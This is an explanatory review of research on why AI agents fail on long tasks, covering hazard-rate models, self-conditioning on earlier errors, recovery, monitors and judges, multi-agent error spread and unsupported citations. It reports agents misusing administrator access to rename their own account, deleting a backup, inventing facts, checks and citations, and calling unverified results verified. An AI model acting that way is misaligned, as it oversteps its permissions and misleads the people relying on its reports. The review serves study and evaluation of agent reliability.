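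Checking with a second AI could take the reader less time than opening every source. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers. Careful people may be more likely to seek a second opinion, though, so the additional sources may not explain all of the difference. A second AI would also help less if both systems relied on the same misleading page. If the doctor gave a second agent only the finished report, the agent could judge the text clear and consistent without discovering that the trial had excluded patients like hers.

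## Whether the error rate changes as a task goes on

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong on its thousandth step as on its first. It underestimates the chance of success on long tasks if errors become rarer as a task goes on, and overestimates it if they become more common.

The dispute is about the hazard rate, the chance that an agent makes a fatal error in the next stretch of a task if it has made none so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines keep running.

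### A constant hazard and the half-life

The simplest assumption is that the hazard, an agent's rate of failure given that it hasn't failed yet, stays constant throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it uses one adjustable number per agent and METR's curve uses two.

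If an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, it has a half-life. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human time t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and 6% of its four-hour tasks.

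The half-life gives the same ratios as the constant-error formula. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's results at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

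If the hazard is constant, an agent that has worked correctly for seven hours is as likely to fail in the eighth as it was in the first. This would suggest that tasks behave like chains of subtasks, where failing any one ruins the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. Ord proposed a constant hazard as a rough pattern in one set of tasks and left open whether it holds elsewhere.

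The people who attempted METR's tasks did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they should have completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (The paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) People may be better than agents at repairing their mistakes, but the graph also combined people of different ability, which can produce the same result.

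### A hazard that seems to fall

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's results with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the half-life formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard stays constant as the task goes on if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Each time the agent gets twice as far into the task, the hazard drops by about a quarter at k = 0.6 and doubles at k = 2.

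Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard rate fell as a task went on. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. Agents' k values clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, while the value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rate was lower throughout a task, not because it fell any faster.

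The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. This helps people who can make many attempts at a very long task, but not those who need short tasks done dependably. With a constant hazard (k = 1), this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds if k = 0.6.

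With k = 0.6, agents would take about three years to go from 50% to 99% reliability at a given task length, instead of the 22 months that a constant hazard implies.

These figures for very high reliability depend heavily on which curve is right, because the two curves diverge widely far from the 50% point. The 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. METR's curve fits the data slightly better. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

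### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Hamilton's result doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. METR's curve is based on tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling curve even if the hazard stays constant within every task.

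Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones at each task length. Its chance of a fatal error in each hour is 10% on an easy task and 50% on a hard one.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Share of all tasks completed | Apparent hazard in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 | 50 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81 | 25 | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73 | 13 | 43% | 19% |
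| 4 hours | 66 | 6 | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43 | under 1 | 22% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls from 30% to 11%, although the agent does not become less error-prone as it works. It fails most hard tasks early, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. A Weibull curve drawn through the one-hour and eight-hour results has a k of about 0.7, close to the values Hamilton found for real agents.

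The hazard within each task could even be rising. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 sets only a minimum for the true k within tasks, which could be 0.6, 1 or 2, depending on how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In one simulation, the fitted k was 0.53 even though the hazard within every task was constant (k = 1).

A mix of constant hazards can produce METR's type of curve only if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In Zhao's fits, 19 of 20 models in METR's newer data met this condition, but only 17 of 32 in the older data did. For the other 15 models in the older data, the curve alone points to a rising hazard, if Zhao's assumptions about the tasks hold.

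Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 half-life paper that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. This weakens the case for the later change of mind, because such a mix would produce a k below 1 for every model. The same problem makes the gap between agents and people harder to interpret, since the human results mix people as well as tasks.

### What repeated runs reveal

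METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take humans the same amount of time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI system attempted the same task several times. If human completion time alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Running each task more than once can also help to estimate the hazard within tasks, because it shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent completes 36% of four-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 13% of the time. With the mix of easy and hard tasks, both succeed 22% of the time, because a task the agent has completed once is probably an easy one.

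That 22% is also the agent's success rate for single runs on eight-hour tasks. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, completing a four-hour task twice carries the same risk as completing an equally difficult eight-hour task once. Zhao's general rule is that the chance of two runs of a task both succeeding equals the chance of one run succeeding on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if k is 1, about 3.2 times if k is 0.6 and about 1.4 times if k is 2. Comparing the two curves therefore gives an estimate of k within tasks, provided the runs are independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

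Zhao applied the rule to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the hazard appeared to rise for all five in the older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But runs that start together can share a fault in the test equipment, which makes their outcomes match more often and the hazard appear to rise. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the result held for all five older models but for only three of the five newer ones with enough data. In the newer data, the result also disappeared for tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated.

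Even a clear result would also depend on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. That may not be true in real work, because a longer job can come with a longer brief and more files, which could make an agent more error-prone from the start. Longer tasks would then fail more often even if the error rate stayed constant within each run.

Final results rarely show whether an agent's error rate rises during a task. Success can fall with task length whether long tasks are harder from the start or become harder along the way, so finding out requires checking the agent's work partway through.

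### Four experiments on the same first steps

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists, and each step multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. For example, if the starting number is 3 and the first entries are 2 and 1, the first step gives 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, and the next step starts from 7. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so only the length should affect the first 24 answers.

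Three of the four experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning turned on. It attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. Zhao preregistered the experiments, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same steps right in 573 of 800 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In the second experiment, the drops were 14.0 and 12.8 points under two settings for the randomness of the model's output. In the third, the drop was 9.5 points. The fourth experiment compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer task. Some of the longer runs gave no readable answer, but even if all of those had been right,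 the drop would have been almost 23 points.

Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens, far fewer than usually cause trouble with long prompts. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and much of the rest appeared when the model had to produce more answers.

Errors also became more frequent as the long runs went on. If a run's average hazard stayed level or fell, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average about 50 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding shortfall at 96 steps was 13 points. This comparison uses tasks of one length, so it doesn't assume that short and long tasks start out equally hard.

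When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task, so the later steps weren't harder in themselves. Restarting removed both the longer lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so the result doesn't show which had caused the errors.

These experiments tested two small models on one artificial task with no tools or searches. They are strong evidence that the first steps of a long task can be harder than the same steps in a short one, but they don't show how often that happens in agents' work. They also show that final results can be misleading. In one comparison, the estimate of k was 7.5 from final results alone and 4.2 from the record of individual steps. Zhao trusts the direction of that difference but not its size.

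### When a model's own errors lead to more

Models may also make more errors because they have already made some. Sinha and colleagues found signs of this in their running-sum task, in which a model looks up the number for each word and adds it to a total. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so earlier mistakes didn't count against later turns. Accuracy still fell as the task went on.

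To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of conversation length, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers in the conversation record with a mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so length alone wasn't causing their errors. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the less accurate these models became.

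Models become more likely to make errors after they have already made some, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that models learn to continue text in the most probable way, and another wrong sum is more probable after many wrong ones. Larger models were just as susceptible.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were about as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after an error-free one. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the record didn't include their earlier reasoning. Training that rewards right answers may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern.

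Even reasoning models can do worse when they see earlier failed attempts at a problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, each with one or two failed attempts. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the models were told to check the attempts before writing a new solution. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the failed attempt than solutions written from scratch were.

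The strongest models tested lost much less accuracy. With one failed attempt in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On a different set of problems from 2025, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85% and Gemini 3 Pro again did not fall. Cheng and colleagues tested these two models only on mathematics, and neither is among the leading models of late 2026.

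The two studies probably differ because the earlier errors were of different kinds. In the running sum, a model needs only its latest total and can ignore how it handled earlier words. A model that sees a failed attempt at the same problem may reuse the approach. Similarly, an agent that returns to its own notes may build on a mistake in them. If it has recorded a 20% relapse rate as a 20% reduction, it may base its next comparison on that misreading.

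Sinha and colleagues also read annotated logs of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a test of household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent can also repeat a mistake because it isn't able to do the task.

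### Falling accuracy and shortened histories

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports rising error rates over a wider range of tasks. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a changing variable, edited strings of text and used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. Over 10,664 runs, average accuracy per step in the longer tasks fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third.

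That fall may be partly due to errors carrying over. Mittal found that models rarely recovered after a first error, and a wrong balance makes the next balance wrong too. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a first error at each of 30 steps, and every step after that error counts as wrong. It would get 90% of the first ten steps right and 60% of the last ten, even though its chance of a first error never changed. The running-sum experiment scores each addition separately, so it is better evidence that models become more error-prone.

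On the tool task, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell abruptly from 100% on chains of two or four links to 20% with eight links and 7% with sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, a model that completed 20% of eight-link chains would complete only about 45% of four-link chains, rather than all of them. The error rate may rise along the chain, or longer chains may be harder from the first link, as in Zhao's arithmetic.

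Mittal also tested whether a shorter history would help, using the three tasks without tools. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the model received only the most recent turns and a carried-over summary of the current state, each doubling cut the odds by about half. Developers often shorten the history to save money and time, but in this test doing so made agents less reliable on long tasks.

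In contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that their models without reasoning lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. In the running-sum task, the model no longer needs anything from old turns, so removing them mainly removes mistakes it might repeat. Mittal suggests that the models in the other study needed their earlier work as support. Whether a shorter history helps therefore depends on what it leaves out. The agent answering the doctor's question about relapse could drop a failed search with little harm, but losing the fact that every patient had at least two earlier episodes could change its conclusion.

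Mittal's study tested old models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, failed even the two-link version of the tool task every time. The tasks are also synthetic, so the rates are a poor guide to how quickly current agents fail at research or software work.

The paper's projections for well-known benchmarks are also unreliable. They start from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and predict 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero.

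One possible explanation is that the projections average the success rates of different models and tasks after raising each rate to the power of the number of steps, though the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. Suppose half the combinations of model and task have a per-step accuracy of 100% and the other half 22%. The average is 61%, but half the combinations would complete every step of a task, whether it had 8 steps or 100. A mixture of reliable and unreliable combinations would then again look like an error rate that falls as the task goes on. Whether or not this explanation is right, the projected figures don't follow from the stated 0.61 and aren't a sound basis for planning around a particular agent.

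### An experiment that would settle the matter

The evidence still lacks a test of current agents on realistic tasks, each given at two lengths. Researchers could write 100 research requests, each in two versions. The short version would ask for specific figures from ten documents. The long version would ask for the same figures and then for figures from ten more documents. An agent would attempt each version eight times, and a program would check the agent's recorded figures after the tenth document and again at the end.

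If the agent did worse on the first ten documents in the long version than in the short version, long tasks would be harder from the start, and nobody could infer the hazard within a task from METR's curve. Comparing the first ten documents with the last ten in the long runs would show directly whether errors became more or less common as the task went on. Swapping the two sets in half of the requests would make the first ten and the last ten equally hard on average.

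A third version could test for self-conditioning. After the tenth document, the researchers would correct every mistake in the agent's record and let it continue. If it then made fewer errors on the remaining documents than agents whose mistakes stayed in place, the earlier errors were causing some of the later ones. If correction made no difference, the length of the task would be a more likely cause of any rise in errors.

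Zhao points out that benchmarks with repeated runs already have part of what is needed to measure whether the error rate changes during a task. They would also need to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and to include tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

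## Whether agents notice and correct their own mistakes

An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than the formula p^n suggests. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps and a task has 100 steps. If it never repairs an error, it succeeds 37% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, it succeeds 61% of the time. Repairing nine in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors, and raises its success rate to 90%.

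To correct a mistake, an agent has to notice it and then undo the work that depends on it. Both steps become harder as more work depends on the mistake.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the doctor's question about relapse goes to a lead agent with several helpers. One helper misreads the trial's 20% relapse rate as a 20% reduction and records it in its notes. It then finds a rival drug that cut relapse by 25% and ranks the rival first, although the original drug cut relapse by a third. The ranking follows correctly from the notes, so checking the helper's logic would not reveal the error. The lead agent, which has never seen the results table, receives the ranking as a finding. Its report recommends the rival and cites both trials, without showing that the recommendation depends on one misread number.

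Wang and colleagues describe a run from a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository or restored its account name.

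The agent twice received information that showed its mistake but did not act either time. It believed it had asked Alex, so waiting seemed sensible at each step.

Mistakes also tend to come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. In software engineering, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. In computer use (here, working in a command-line terminal), the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this difference probably comes from the tasks, because wrong steps would cluster in runs on hard tasks even if no mistake caused another. But when the researchers had language models classify the mistakes, the share that were new rather than consequences of earlier ones fell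 from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. These included 29 runs of Magentic-One and 59 of CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialist agents. The Alex Turner run isn't one of the 95. Claude recorded where each error originated, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

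The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the resulting failure typically appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it never performed. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never worked on the real question.

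In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its prompt but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

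An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents sometimes responded by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but not the false belief, so the agent soon returned to the same loop.

That last result is less damning than it sounds. The sample contains only failures, so the study can't show how often agents also ignore evidence in successful runs. It also can't show how often agents recover from mistakes, because it recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, which excludes any fault an agent had fully corrected.

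The records also come from a language model, and no human has checked a sample of them. Independent human labels give them some support. For 88 of the runs, other researchers had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and Claude's answer was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. The logs come from collections published in 2025, and Magentic-One dates from 2024, so current models may make better use of contrary evidence.

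A text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, found 25 Magentic-One runs in which a content filter crashed the directing agent and the harness then issued its own answer. In 21 of them, the human labelers blamed a different agent, usually the one that browses the web. A developer who relied on their labels could work on improving the browsing agent without preventing the crashes.

### How often agents recover

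Measuring recovery requires studying successful runs as well as failed ones. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. In 38.5%, they never noticed their first mistake. When they did notice it, an error message had usually alerted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

Agents can correct their own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it.

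If we add those 433 or so runs to the 1,184 failures, agents succeeded in about 27% of the runs that contained an error. The other study's rate was similar, at 30.5%, but both studies used many runs from Terminal-Bench, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents may repair a much larger share of their individual mistakes, because both rates count a run as one failure even if the agent repaired five mistakes and failed because of a sixth.

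Recovery from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback from outside the model. In software engineering, agents missed their first mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed what they had overlooked. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman's team treats this contrast as provisional, and differences in difficulty may explain part of it.

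Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). In successful runs, agents responded to at least one sign before it was too late 92% of the time, compared with 37% in failed runs. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took 12, often because the agent kept trying to fix something that wasn't the cause.

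Signs of a mistake can also come too late. In the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, but the first visible sign typically appeared around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder, and the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came 21 steps after the mistake.

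Agents get even less feedback when they do research, because no program tests what they write. Zhan and colleagues traced how one hallucination led to another in deep research agents. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. But across the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination.

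This looks much milder than Wang's result partly because Zhan's 1.8% is a share of planned actions, while Wang counted the runs in which agents kept and reused a false belief (74 of 95). If an agent plans 60 actions, 1.8% is about one per run, and that leaves out later claims that repeat a false one. Errors may also spread less in research than in other work, since a false claim about one drug needn't affect the section on another.

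Deep research agents may overlook a correction even after finding it. Zhan's team found that agents relied most on documents from early in the search, even when later ones were more relevant. The agents also ignored 84% of highly relevant passages in small groups of similar passages, compared with 74% of those in large groups. If five health websites repeat a wrong figure and the agent opens the journal article with the correct one last, it is more likely to ignore the article because it came late and no other source matches it. As with Zhan's other results, these patterns may be weaker on everyday questions.

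An agent's own checks can make matters worse by giving it a reason to stop. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, classified failures in 310 runs of an agent that investigates faults in IT systems. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure, and agents often declared success without checking their diagnosis against the facts. Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 with gpt-oss-120b, which performed worse on this test. The article lists incorrect verification both as a fatal fault and as one that agents can recover from, so a bad check evidently raises the risk of failure without making it certain.

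Newer models probably recover more often than these figures suggest. Agents can now complete software tasks that take a person about a week, and they probably couldn't do so without repairing mistakes along the way. But a higher success rate doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better repairs and how much from fewer mistakes.

### Finding the first wrong step

A second model that could identify an agent's first mistake might stop the run before the agent built on it. Rahman's team gave six models the complete logs of failed runs and asked them to find the step where the first mistake occurred. The best scores were 27% in software engineering, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32% in computer use, from GPT-5.5. Both kinds of run averaged about 30 steps. On science runs, which averaged ten steps, GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The models often came close. In software engineering, for example, GPT-5.5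 named the exact step 22% of the time and was within three steps of it 49% of the time.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, report a best score of 65.8% among 20 models, using 1,000 runs in which people had labelled every step. The higher score doesn't mean that their models were twice as good at finding mistakes, because Fan's team also gave credit when a model correctly found no error in an error-free run. For example, if half the runs were error-free, a model that recognised 90% of those but found the first mistake in only 40% of the others would score 65%. Fan's runs were also shorter on average. The models tended to label wrong steps as correct, which is the more dangerous bias in a checker.

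Finding mistakes while the agent is still working is harder, because the checker can't see how the run ends. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of each log and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the doomed runs. It flagged fewer than 9% before the point of no return, so its alarms mostly came too late to prevent the failure.

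### Whether more agents help

A team of agents could catch one member's mistake or pass it on to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how many other agents adopted it. Because the error was planted, the study doesn't show how often natural errors spread. An agent was more likely to accept the claim after receiving it from several others. If each mention has an independent 20% chance of persuading an agent, three mentions have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). The agent may treat them as three confirmations, even though all three come from one source.

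*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with the same total computing budget for each. The paper reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4.

It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but the figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. For wrong answers, the paper gives a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates also show much smaller differences:

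| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The independent agents could not correct one another, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

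The type of task mattered far more. On financial analysis, using a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate fell from 57% for a single agent to 17% for a team of independent agents. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents had little work to divide and used up their budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

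Later work gives mixed results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a preregistered test of Kim's principles on tasks that involve a user, concludes that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". But in *Agensh* (2026), increasing the number of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol from one to 128 raised the average share of tests passed on five demanding tasks from 19% to 29%. Every team had six hours, so 128 agents could do far more total work than one, whereas Kim's teams had to share a fixed budget. Extra agents can therefore be worthwhile when saving time matters more than saving money.

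The way agents share information also matters. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), ordinary teams gained less as they grew, or got worse, but a team with a shared store of messages kept improving up to 128 agents. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step, it did little harm because it published nothing and no other agent had to wait for it. This result doesn't show how the team would cope with an agent that published a confident falsehood, which others could then build on.

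### Checks that might stop an error

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which safeguards could have caught each of the 95 failures. An independent judge could have caught 74% of them, acceptance criteria fixed at the start 67%, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment 43%. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 37%. Claude made these judgements from the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

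An independent judge helps only if it doesn't share the agent's mistake. Suppose 10% of an agent's claims are wrong and the judge misses one in five of those. Then 2% of the agent's claims are wrong and get through. If the judge shares the agent's misconception on half of the wrong claims and misses all of them, while still missing one in five of the rest, 6% get through.

A checker can repeat a mistake because it uses the same model, which may misread the same table, or because it works from the same notes. Even a much better model may have no reason to object if it sees only "20% reduction" in the helper's notes. To catch the mistake, it would have to open the trial and find the rates of 30% and 20%. In Wang's sample, 44 failures involved an incorrect check. The checkers accepted invented facts, repeated bad decisions based on the same information, or approved a solution to the wrong task.

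There is some experimental evidence that judges help when they choose between finished attempts. Rahman's team trained a small model called Scout on human-labelled mistakes. An agent made several attempts at each task, and Scout picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Scout's choices succeeded on 90.2% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, only slightly more than the 76.8% for a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

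Fan and colleagues got a similar result on GAIA questions with eight attempts each. Their best judge chose a correct attempt 57% of the time when it assessed only the outcome of each attempt, and 64% when it also assessed the individual steps. At least one attempt was correct for 77% of the questions, which is the highest score any judge could have reached, so this one still passed over some right answers.

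Acceptance criteria specify in advance what a finished answer must contain. For the doctor's question, they could require the relapse rate in both groups, the length of follow-up and the kind of patients in the trial. Zhao's live monitor provides some evidence for this approach. When the researchers gave it the task's name and main requirements, rather than the name alone, it caught 29% of the runs that would fail, up from 18%. Among runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, it caught 22%, up from 3%. The criteria should come from the user's original request, because a manager that has misunderstood the task would write criteria for the wrong task.

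Rechecking against the environment means testing a belief with a tool before acting on it. In the Alex Turner run, the agent could have checked the name of the person who received its message. The high recovery rate in software engineering supports this approach, though it doesn't come from a controlled test. Sebin and colleagues recommend blocking an agent from closing an incident until a tool confirms, for example, that the alert has cleared. In earlier experiments they cite, rewording instructions improved performance by at most 15.6%, while changes to the system, such as fixed rules for when to stop, improved it by at most 53%. In research, the nearest equivalent is reopening the source, which can confirm that a trial reported a number but not that the trial was sound.

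Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's earlier state, would have been enough in 35 of Wang's 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it after being restored. Restoring a checkpoint also requires choosing how far back to go. Judges often miss the first mistake by a few steps, so it would be safer to go back several steps further than the step the judge identifies.

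A checkpoint also can't reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the renamed chat account back to its old name. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data. If the move then failed, the agent would have no way to recover, even if it noticed its mistake at once.

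## Whether cited sources support what agents write

Since no program tests a research report, the reader's main protection is its citations, which help only if the cited pages confirm what the agent wrote. Researchers who have checked the pages estimate that they fail to do so anywhere from about 3% to more than 60% of the time. The estimates differ largely because the researchers ask different questions about a citation.

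### Five ways a citation can fail

Suppose the doctor's report says that relapse fell from 30% to 20% and gives a link.

| Question | How the doctor's link could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The agent made up a plausible address on a medical journal's website. |
| Does it open? | The journal has moved the article, and the old address no longer works. |
| Is it on the subject? | The link leads to a study of a different disease. |
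| Does it support the sentence? | The link leads to a review of the drug's side effects, which gives no relapse rates. |
| Is it a source worth trusting? | The link leads to a shop that sells the drug and quotes both rates without naming the trial. |

A program can check in seconds whether a cited page opens. A person or another model has to read the page to judge whether it supports the sentence citing it. They also need to know who wrote the page and what evidence it is based on to judge whether it is trustworthy.

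An agent can cite the wrong source for a correct claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, describes a model that reported a vaccine's efficacy as about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the article number it gave belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

### How citations go wrong

Some bad links come from the model's memory. A web address is just text, so a model can write a plausible one without having visited the page. GLM-5.1, one of the models in Jeong's study, gave registration numbers for clinical trials from memory, and some of them didn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that none of the dead links from four OpenAI models had a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public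 archive of old web pages. This suggests that these models also produced the addresses from memory, because if they had taken them from search results, some of the pages would probably have existed once.

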